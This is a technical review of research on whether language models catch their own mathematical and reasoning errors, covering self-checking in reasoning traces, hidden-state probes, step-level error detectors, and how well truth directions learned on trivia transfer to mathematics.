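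Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which is full of corrections that begin with words such as "Wait", while a typical example in ordinary training data has none. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the other models' blind spot by 89.3%. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy with reasoning mode off from 12% to 87%, slightly above its accuracy with the mode on.

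Tests with inserted errors make catching mistakes look easier than it is. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as if they were the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For the rest, the model may not have known the right answer, in which case a reminder to check would not help.

Strong models also have trouble checking their own solutions to difficult problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also had the most difficulty with Gemini's errors, so those errors may have been harder to spot. Training can help, at least for small models. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that they judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task.

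### Whether recalculating in text helps

A model can get around the order of its layers by writing the calculation out again. Once "5 + 8 = 13" is in the text, the 13 enters at the first layer, and the middle layers can compare it with the 16. Even heads that only match digits could then detect the mistake.

Matching numbers works well when the right one is already in the text. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target, such as 28 from 20, 14 and 40. After each attempt, the model compares its result with the target in the prompt. When the researchers switched off just three attention heads, the model no longer recognized its correct solutions.

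The experiment was repeated on a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, with 351 heads switched off. This model also rejected correct solutions at first, but it then usually made up for the failed check by recalculating in writing, with remarks such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

However, most of the rechecking in long reasoning traces leaves the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer. The models had 7 to 685 billion parameters and were tested on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the rechecks confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. This rechecking used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%.

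The 2% figure understates how useful the rechecks are, because many of them followed an answer that was already right. It also leaves out mistakes that the models fixed before reaching their first answer. Still, the small gain in accuracy shows that the models did not correct most of their wrong first answers.

Rechecking fixes some kinds of errors better than others. In *Discover and Prove* (2026), a system for proving theorems with a proof checker, having the model verify its own answers reduced minor calculation errors in algebra and number theory from nine to four. It did not substantially reduce failures to understand the problem, which were frequent in combinatorics. A model that misreads a question will probably misread it again when it checks its answer.

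Recalculating can miss a model's own confident arithmetic errors. The models in the apple study could compute 5 + 8 = 13, so recalculating would have exposed the inserted 16. But if a model gives high probability to a wrong answer, such as 366 for 47 × 8, it is likely to produce that answer again, and the two results will then agree. The model has a better chance of catching the error with a different method, such as 50 × 8 − 3 × 8 = 400 − 24 = 376, or with a calculator.

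## What hidden states reveal about mathematical errors

When the models in the apple study accepted "5 + 8 = 16", their upper layers still contained 13. If this is common, a separate program could read the right answer from the activations, compare it with what the model writes, and flag an error when the two differ. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tested this on three-digit addition with Google's Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Most of the detectors were right more than 90% of the time.

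### Reading a digit from the activations

Gemma writes one digit at a time, so after reading "327 + 471 =" it writes the hundreds digit next. The researchers saved the hidden state at the equals sign and tried to predict only that digit from it. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these, so predicting only that digit left out very little.

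The researchers trained several kinds of probe on sums from a set of 800, about half of which the model had got wrong. One kind, the circular probe, follows from the finding that models store digits as positions on a circle. It learns two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and turns a hidden state x into an angle and then into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x)

digit = 10 × θ / 2π

Here atan2 gives the angle of the point with height w₁·x and horizontal position w₂·x, and 2π is a full circle. If w₁·x is 0.95 and w₂·x is −0.31, the angle is 108°, or three tenths of a circle, so the digit is 3.

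One circular probe, trained to predict the digit the model was about to write, reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers. Another, trained to predict the correct digit, also exceeded 90%. The second probe can't have simply copied the model's output, which was right only half the time. A probe that treated the digit as a quantity along a straight line failed at both tasks.

The researchers then built error detectors in two ways. Some ran both probes and flagged an error when the predicted digits differed. Others were trained directly on the labels "right" and "wrong". The best designs reached about 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for Phi-3-Mini, for subtraction, and for numbers of up to five digits.

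Errors are much rarer in ordinary use than in this balanced set. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers would raise about 99 true alarms and 495 false ones on 10,000 of Gemma's sums.

### Whether the probe finishes the sum itself

A probe might predict the correct digit because the model has computed it. But the hidden state also contains information about the two numbers being added, so the probe might instead learn to add them itself.

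To test this, the researchers trained probes at layer 5 of 26 to read the digits of the two numbers, which they did with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes at that layer could not predict the correct sum, which became readable only in the upper layers. The probes that predict the sum must therefore rely partly on the model's own computation.

This control rules out the possibility that the probe computes the whole sum, but the probe could still be computing the last step. A small network could hardly learn addition from raw digits with only 560 training examples. In the upper layers, however, the model may have already worked out that the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, which would leave the probe much less to compute. The researchers accept this possibility and think the probes most plausibly refine "partial, noisy information" about the result.

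The carry errors described earlier suggest that a detector might need very little information to score well. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B got the first digit wrong almost only when the tens added up to 9, which happens in about one sum in ten. Suppose Gemma 2 2B fails in the same way. Then all 400 wrong sums in the set would have tens that add up to 9, but only about 40 of the 400 right ones would. A detector that flagged every such sum would be right in about 760 of 800 cases, or 95%, without any information about the result.

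Predicting the correct digit would be just as easy. For 147 + 255, the only plausible first digits are 3 and 4. In this set, the model would have chosen the wrong one in 400 of the 440 sums of this kind, so a probe that read the model's choice and predicted the other digit would also score 95%.

This explanation is a conjecture, because the study does not report results by type of carry. One could test it using only sums whose tens digits add up to 9, half of which Gemma answered correctly and half incorrectly. The experiment shows that the activations are enough to predict most of Gemma's addition errors, but not that the model "knows" the right digit.

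### Word problems and second attempts

The researchers next took GSM8K problems that need only addition, filled in random three-digit numbers, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on these steps were right 80% to 90% of the time. Detectors trained only on plain sums were right about 85% of the time on these steps, so the signal they use must be present in both settings.

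The researchers also used a detector to prompt the model for corrections. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, and of those flagged, 178 were wrong and 22 were right. After each flagged step, they inserted a message saying the step looked suspicious and had the model redo the sum. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 right answers unchanged. When the message announced a careful step-by-step recalculation, the model corrected only 11.

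Gemma failed to fix almost nine in ten of the errors even after a warning about the exact step. A calculator would have fixed them all, so detectors would be more useful for steps that a calculator can't check, such as the choice of a method.

### Intermediate answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try again, so one trace can contain several answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. They split the traces of six open models at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to mark the answer in each piece as right or wrong. The probes took the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece as input, and many of the best ones were linear.

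The table gives AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, with calibration error in brackets. MATH is a set of competition problems, and KnowLogic consists of logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2025 | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of problem | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.07) |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
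| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | – | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | – |

Probes moved between GSM8K and MATH lost little performance. On AIME, every transferred probe was badly calibrated, even the one trained on logic puzzles, which ranked the answers well. The AIME figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems. For the other five models, probes trained and tested on the same type of problem had calibration errors of 0.01 to 0.04 on GSM8K, 0.03 to 0.13 on MATH and 0.08 to 0.14 on AIME. The paper's summary, which puts all the errors below 0.1, is therefore slightly too favorable.

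The probes could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model wrote it. On MATH, the probes' accuracy rose from 65% a tenth of the way through a piece to 79% at the end. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers in the training data were right, so a program that always predicted a right answer might do about as well. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence, since such a program would get 0.5.

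Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. This cut token use on MATH by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. The result fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most rechecking confirms the first answer. Stopping early makes the model faster, but it can't help with problems where the model never reaches the right answer.

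The early-stopping test also limited each trace to 10,000 tokens. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found that 56.7% of traces exceeded this limit when a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family attempted AIME 2025. A test that excludes unfinished traces may therefore miss many of the hardest cases.

### Scoring every step

A solution can go wrong at a step that doesn't state an answer. Researchers usually look for such steps with a process reward model, a separate language model that reads the text and grades each step. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a transformer of fewer than 10 million parameters that reads the hidden states of every token in a step. The paper compares this transformer with reward models up to 810 times larger.

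The training data consisted of about 32,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. A language model with access to the correct final answer labeled each step. The results were similar whether the labels came from DeepSeek-R1 or from the model that had written the solutions.

The measure of performance is the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the detector flags. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of steps that are wrong, so 0.5 can be a good result when errors are rare. The table shows the scores for steps written by Qwen3-8B. ProofNet contains university-level proofs.

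| Method | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| P(True) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Token probability | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Hidden-state probe, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The probe did far better than the measures that need no training and came close to the much larger reward model, except on proofs, where all the methods did poorly. With Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, the probe matched the reward model on MATH (0.68 against 0.67) but fell far behind it on GSM8K (0.54 against 0.93).

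Better detection led to only small gains in accuracy. When a hidden-state probe chose among ten solutions by Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MATH was at most 94.4%, compared with 92.4% for a single attempt. On GSM8K it was 96.1%, lower than the 97.6% from a simple majority vote. In another test, the probe chose which partial solutions the model should continue. This raised accuracy on GSM8K to as much as 98.8%, but accuracy on MATH was only 84% to 87%, lower than with a single attempt.

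### Where in a solution the signal appears

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, treated the hidden states at successive steps as points on a path. They had Llama-3.1-8B solve GSM8K problems in steps labeled "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and saved the hidden state just before each label and just before the final answer.

Right and wrong solutions followed similar paths at first. Between the first two labels, the hidden state moved 170.1 units on average in right solutions and 169.8 in wrong ones. Between the last step and the answer, it moved 115.0 units in right solutions and 101.6 in wrong ones. A classifier that used the first steps averaged an AUROC of 0.63 across layers. One that used the final hidden state and the last movement averaged 0.83 and reached 0.87 at the best layer.

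Longer solutions are more often wrong, so a classifier could detect errors by measuring length. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, and features of the model's token probabilities gave 0.77. The path features reached 0.85, averaged over three runs, and balancing the solutions by length hardly changed this score.

In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) also found the clearest signal near the end of a solution. They trained decision trees on hidden states from many positions in Llama-3.1-8B's solutions. Predictions from some early positions were also clearly better than chance, especially those from the first few tokens on MATH. The model cannot have made a mistake by then, so a detector at those positions probably detects problems that the model tends to fail.

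### Errors and difficult problems

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report the highest score of these studies on written-out solutions. Their linear probe, trained on 100 examples, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to 200 other MATH problems. The AUROC was 0.82 for agreement across five samples, 0.72 for P(True) and 0.67 for stated confidence. The model rated its confidence at an average of 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. In 65% of the wrong solutions, it stated a confidence of at least 4 while the probe's estimated risk of error was above one half.

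So the probe can catch many errors that the model says it is confident about. But 0.95 is the best case. On new problems, the same method scored between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. The paper also reports 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B, but only from cross-validation on the 100 training problems. That model solved 33% of them, while the 3-billion-parameter version solved 53%, so some of its errors may have been unfinished or badly formatted answers, which would be easy for a probe to spot.

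To measure how much of the signal comes from problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues had the 3-billion-parameter model write five solutions to each of 50 problems. In the 18 problems with both right and wrong solutions, the average risk score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. This gap of 0.55 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gap was close to zero.

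Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains the difference with a formula. Among all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, let λ be the share in which both are answers to the same problem. Then

AUROC = λ × AUROC(same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different problems)

A detector that measures only difficulty gives all answers to one problem the same score, so its AUROC within a problem is exactly 0.5. But when a test includes only one answer per problem, λ is 0, and difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe that reads the first tokens of a trace. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496 within problems, no better than guessing.

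This result concerns early tokens, and probes that read the finished answer may do better. Sun and colleagues used one solution per problem, so their test has the same weakness, but the rise from 0.63 to 0.83 suggests that later hidden states contain more than an early estimate of the problem's difficulty. Another check is to compare probes with classifiers that read only the written text. In Yuan and colleagues' test, a text-only classifier scored 0.59 on the first step of a solution, while the probe scored 0.79. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) applies a stricter standard, concluding that a probe uses the hidden states only if it meets a fixed margin in this comparison.

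Users can still use a measure of difficulty to decide which answers to check, but not to decide which of two answers to the same problem is right. This may be why Yuan and colleagues' probe was poor at choosing among 12 solutions. At least one solution was right for 88% of the problems, but the probe chose a right one for 62%, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for majority vote. Orgad and colleagues had more success using a probe to choose among 30 answers.

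### Signals that a probe can read but the model may not use

If a direction v in the activations separates right from wrong reasoning, adding a multiple of it to a hidden state h while the model writes might improve the reasoning:

h′ = h + βv

where β sets the strength. Nwadike and colleagues carried out the most systematic test, with a model of only 3 million parameters that they trained from scratch on a number puzzle called ChainSearch. The small size let them examine nearly every part of the model.

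Each puzzle gives six numbers and a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model might first write 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450. If the model gives up on this attempt, it writes a marker and returns to the original six numbers. It can then try 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. Every step has an exact label because a computer can determine whether the target is still reachable from the remaining numbers. Studies of ordinary word problems have to rely on another model's judgment to label steps.

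The trained model solved 71% of the puzzles. Probes could predict from the activations whether the final answer would be right, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end of a trace. Some of this rise is expected, because by then a reader can often tell from the written trace whether the search has found the target. The AUROC also applies only to the final answer. Whether the target was still reachable was a separate label, and the directions for the two labels were typically about 60° apart even in the attention heads, where they were most alike.

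The researchers built three kinds of directions: a probe's weights, the difference between the average activations of right and wrong cases, and a vector trained directly to make correct final answers more likely. They added these to different parts of the model, at different positions and strengths, and compared the results with unchanged runs on the same puzzles.

None of the directions reliably helped. In tests on attention heads with 256 puzzles, about 74 answers would have been wrong without any change, given a success rate of 71%, and no setting corrected more than five. One setting that corrected five used the difference of averages and spoiled four other answers, while another used the trained vector and spoiled three. Adding the probe's direction to all 22 attention heads corrected three answers and spoiled seven. The changes altered the length of the model's traces and how often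 it went back, but they did not improve its reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues reached a similar result with larger models and concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Moving the hidden states away from the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Replacing hidden states from wrong solutions with those from right ones did not help, and blending the two in equal parts reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

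That is too strong as a general claim, because blending two sets of hidden states can disrupt a model for many reasons, and one failed intervention does not prove that no other would work. The "critique vector" of Phan and colleagues did help models recover from inserted errors. Sun and colleagues had some success with a different method, which moved hidden states toward the average path of correct solutions whenever they strayed too far from it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, but hardly changed on shorter ones. The groups of six- and seven-step problems were probably small, since the percentages match gains of 13 problems out of 171 and 5 out of 65. The method also makes the whole path more typical, so the gains do not show that the model uses a correctness signal.

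Even a perfect detector might not help a model correct itself, because the model often lacks a better method. When Yuan and colleagues asked models to revise only solutions known to be wrong, accuracy rose by one percentage point. Sun and colleagues had their model write another step whenever their classifier predicted a failure. This corrected 26 of 90 wrong solutions but made 14 right ones wrong, raising accuracy on the whole test by 0.9 percentage points.

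### Conditions that the successful tests share

Nearly all the high scores come from probes trained and tested on the same kind of task. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate detector for almost every dataset. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on GSM8K, and its score fell from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on MATH and 0.64 on a test of general knowledge. Going from factual statements to mathematics is a bigger change of task than either of these.

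Most of the tests also gave the detector clearly separated steps. When Sun and colleagues let the model answer GSM8K questions in any format, their classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.60, although the kind of question had not changed. The addition detectors' accuracy fell to 72% when Gemma explained its sums in ordinary sentences. A detector trained on one layout may learn features of that layout. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes an extreme case where a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning perfectly because the tasks had different formats. Ni and colleagues' work on reasoning models is a partial exception, since they treated each sentence of a free-form trace as a step and still found a useful signal.

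The tests also mix errors made at all confidence levels. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so good results on uncertain errors can hide poor ones on confident errors. Suppose 70% of a model's errors vary from sample to sample and a detector scores 0.95 on them, while the other 30% recur in every sample and it scores 0.65 on those. The overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86, about the same as the best results for reasoning traces. Yuan and colleagues counted errors with high stated confidence, but none of these studies reports a separate score for errors that the model repeats.

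## Whether detectors built on facts work on mathematics

Labeled answers to factual questions are easy to collect, so it would be convenient if a detector trained on them also worked on mathematics. The first evidence was mixed. The predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia did well on simple arithmetic but much worse on GSM8K word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same split in a similar test that used a single direction in the hidden states of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

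### A direction learned from trivia

The researchers recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each trivia question, before it wrote anything. The direction was the difference between the average hidden state for questions the model then answered correctly and the average for those it got wrong. They applied this direction unchanged to other questions, such as which country a city is in, what 531 times 955 is, and GSM8K problems. For comparison, they also asked each model how confident it was and trained classifiers on only the text of the trivia questions. The table shows AUROC, and its fifth column gives the result for whichever of these two alternatives did better on arithmetic.

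| Model | Trivia | Cities | Arithmetic | Best alternative on arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

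On arithmetic, the trivia direction beat the best alternative by roughly 0.16 to 0.35 in five of the models, but for Llama 3.3 70B, the model's stated confidence did better. The paper's text gives an advantage of 28 to 39 points, which does not match its table. On GSM8K, the direction was close to guessing, and the alternatives also stayed below 0.60. Training on more trivia questions, up to the full set of roughly 48,500, left the GSM8K score near 0.5.

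This failure could mean that the hidden states contain no information about success on word problems, or that they contain it in a different direction. Training a direction on GSM8K itself can help show which is true. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did this and used both directions as yes-or-no classifiers. On GSM8K, the trivia classifier was right 50% of the time and the GSM8K classifier was right 65% to 67% of the time. These figures apparently give equal weight to right and wrong answers, since otherwise a classifier that always predicted failure would score 89% for Mistral 7B, which solved only 10.7% of the problems. On trivia, the trivia classifier was right 67% to 75% of the time. The hidden states therefore contain a signal for word problems, and in some models it is about as strong as the signal for trivia, but the trivia direction does not capture it.

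Part of the problem is that the researchers read each model at the layer that worked best for trivia. At the best layer for GSM8K, the trivia direction scored between 0.55 and 0.68, and for Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 0.50 at layer 76 to 0.63 at layer 32. The researchers probably chose the best GSM8K layer using the test problems, which would somewhat inflate the scores there.

The prompts also asked for just a number, so the models had to solve the word problems without writing out their steps, and they got only 11% to 44% right. The test therefore measures how well one can predict a model's success on an unusually hard version of the task, but not whether a trivia detector could find an error in a written solution.

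### From one operation to three

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used true and false equations with one, two or three operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52" and "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", to see how the length of a calculation matters. The false results were off by 1 to 10. The paper also used statements about cities, some of which required counting. The model read each statement in a single pass and wrote nothing, so the probes measured whether a given statement was true, not whether the model's own answer was right.

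In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe could tell true from false statements about a single city almost perfectly from layer 4. The truth of arithmetic statements became readable only in much later layers. This fits the earlier finding that the model computes arithmetic results in its later layers. A detector that reads the layer that works best for facts may therefore be reading too early a layer for arithmetic.

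At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation did well on other one-operation equations, worse on those with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. Even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on new ones when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. In that case, no direction lets a linear probe separate correct equations from incorrect ones well. Perhaps the model had not worked out the result by the time it reached the last token.

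However, the one-operation probe transferred well from mathematics to simple facts. It averaged 0.96 on three city tasks, which included negated statements and pairs of facts, and scored 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. Some probes also failed to transfer between factual tasks. In two of these tasks, statements gave the number of listed cities that were in a given country, with either two or five cities listed. A probe trained on the two-city task scored 0.57 on the five-city task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five cities. The problem began with lists of three cities. The model can check two cities separately, but it has to keep count for longer lists.

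Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. The direction they learned from trivia questions worked on single operations but failed on word problems. In both studies, the number of steps in a problem seems to matter more than whether its subject is geography or arithmetic.

The wording around a statement also affects the detector. Putting the instruction "Is the following correct?" before the simple city statements made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statements. Different versions of the instruction produced similar directions. Arithmetic probes trained on bare equations lost only some accuracy when the instruction was added. A developer who changes the prompt should therefore test the detector again, even if the task stays the same.

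A probe can score almost perfectly on its training task without detecting truth. Between layers 4 and 10, the probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked false negated statements above true ones in almost every comparison, for an AUROC near 0. It had evidently learned a property of affirmative sentences that happened to coincide with truth.

The experiment measures difficulty by the number of operations, but equations with more operations are also longer. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Their models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may well complete more steps in one pass.

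### Why working directions can be perpendicular

A probe can separate right from wrong answers on trivia, and another can do so on word problems, even if the two have nothing in common. An invented example with two numbers per hidden state shows how. On trivia, suppose right answers average (2, 1) and wrong ones (−2, 1). The direction between them is (4, 0). On word problems, right answers average (5, 3) and wrong ones (5, −1), which gives the direction (0, 4). The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

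cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions is (4 × 0 + 0 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 0, so the directions are perpendicular. Each probe's score is the distance along its direction from the midpoint of its own training data. That midpoint is (0, 1) for trivia and (5, 1) for word problems.

| Average hidden state | Trivia probe | Word-problem probe |
|---|---|---|
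| Trivia, right (2, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Trivia, wrong (−2, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| Word problem, right (5, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| Word problem, wrong (5, −1) | 5 | −2 |

The trivia probe gives right and wrong solutions to word problems the same score, which is far above zero. Its AUROC on them is therefore 0.5, and it would label every wrong solution correct with high confidence.

A detector can misclassify many answers on a new task even when it still ranks them well. For Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on arithmetic, but with the cutoff chosen on trivia it classified only 52% of the answers correctly. A new cutoff would fix this, but it would not help in the example, because the scores there are identical.

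Directions that are not quite perpendicular share some signal. If hidden states follow bell curves of equal width in every direction, and the best direction for word problems has an AUROC of 0.90, then a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to it would score 0.74. One with a cosine of 0.15 would score 0.58.

### What the angles look like in real models

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared probes for seven question sets in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The sets included GSM8K and SVAMP, which has simpler arithmetic word problems. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the finished answer. Probes for one set of general-knowledge questions also worked on the others, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well to the rest.

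In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes for two similar trivia sets had a cosine above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. The paper calls these other pairs near-orthogonal, which is too strong, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°. Each hidden state has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions would nearly always have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04, so a value of 0.2 or 0.3 would suggest real overlap. The cosines explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on a new task.

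The researchers then trained probes that could use only a few of the 3,584 numbers. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used, compared with more than 30% for the similar trivia sets. But this method can exaggerate the differences. When several numbers carry the same information, such a probe tends to use only one of them, and which one can depend on chance.

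Low cosines also occur outside mathematics. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found values between −0.15 and 0.15 in two small models for school science, biology and questions about common misconceptions. The direction from the science questions still helped to choose answers in related exam subjects, where it was right 6 to 20 percentage points more often than the models' token probabilities.

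One reason for such surprises is that the ordinary cosine treats every dimension alike, although hidden states hardly vary along most of them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a version that takes this into account:

cos_Σ(v, w) = (vᵀΣw) / (√(vᵀΣv) × √(wᵀΣw))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the hidden states vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular by the ordinary formula. If the hidden states have a variance of 9 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, with no correlation, the new formula gives (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. The two probes would then rank most answers similarly. In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

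Ying and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that tasks have no common truth direction if probes don't transfer between them. Their probes transferred well among five kinds of true and false statements, such as definitions, facts about the world and logical inferences. The same probes scored about 0.55 on lies in which a model changed its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the tasks did well on all of them.

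The two-number example allows this too. Multiplying each hidden state by (1, 3) gives an average of 5 for right trivia answers and 1 for wrong ones, and 14 for right word-problem solutions and 2 for wrong ones. Any cutoff between 2 and 5 therefore separates the right averages from the wrong ones on both tasks, although the directions for the two tasks are perpendicular. The tests in Llama-3.3-70B did not include multi-step arithmetic, so for mathematics such a direction remains only a possibility.

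Azizian and colleagues' results partly support this view. When they trained one probe on all seven tasks, it did only slightly worse than seven separate probes. When they left one task out of the training, the probe did much worse on that task. A neural network with 16 specialized parts did no better, and neither the network nor any weighted sum of the probe directions for the other six tasks matched a probe trained on the missing task.

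A single probe can thus work on several tasks without relying on anything they share. Adding together separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks at once. The combined probe works on the tasks its parts were trained on because each part has little effect on the others, but that is no reason to expect it to work on a new task. A developer can probably build one detector for both facts and mathematics, but would still need labeled mathematics to train it.

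### Detectors trained on mathematics itself

The *OpenHalDet* comparison by Li and colleagues covers 17 datasets and trains detectors separately on each, so its results show how well detectors perform on a familiar task. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers. The table gives AUROC averaged over four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It lists all eight detectors that read the model's internals, followed by four that do not. TheoremQA contains questions that require a theorem from mathematics or science.

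| Detector | What it uses | TriviaQA | GSM8K | SVAMP | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Last token and average over the answer | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | Hidden state of the answer | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| PRISM | Hidden state after a guiding prompt | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states at two tokens | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
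| EigenScore | Hidden states of several samples | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| CCS | Contrasting pairs of hidden states | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ICR Probe | Changes from layer to layer | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HaloScope | Main directions of variation | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| True/false judgment | Model's verdict on its answer | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Token probability | One answer | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
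| Sampled probability | Several answers | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Agreement | Wording of several answers | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

With suitable training data, detecting errors in word problems is roughly as feasible as detecting errors in answers to ordinary questions. Across the benchmark's eight question-answering sets, MIND averaged 0.77 and Azaria and Mitchell's probe 0.78, about the same as on GSM8K. The best probes scored about 0.1 higher on TriviaQA, an easy case, than on GSM8K.

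On GSM8K, the best hidden-state probe scored slightly higher than the model's own judgment, 0.77 to 0.74. On SVAMP, the model's own judgment scored highest. The advantage of using hidden states was clearest on TheoremQA, where MIND scored 0.80 and the best method without them scored 0.71. The weaker hidden-state detectors did worse than plain token probability on GSM8K, so access to hidden states does not by itself make a detector better.

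Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored between 0.81 and 0.83 for three of the models but only 0.60 for Qwen3-14B. Token probability scored 0.74 for Qwen3-14B, so a developer who chose the probe for that model because of its results on Llama would have picked the worse detector.

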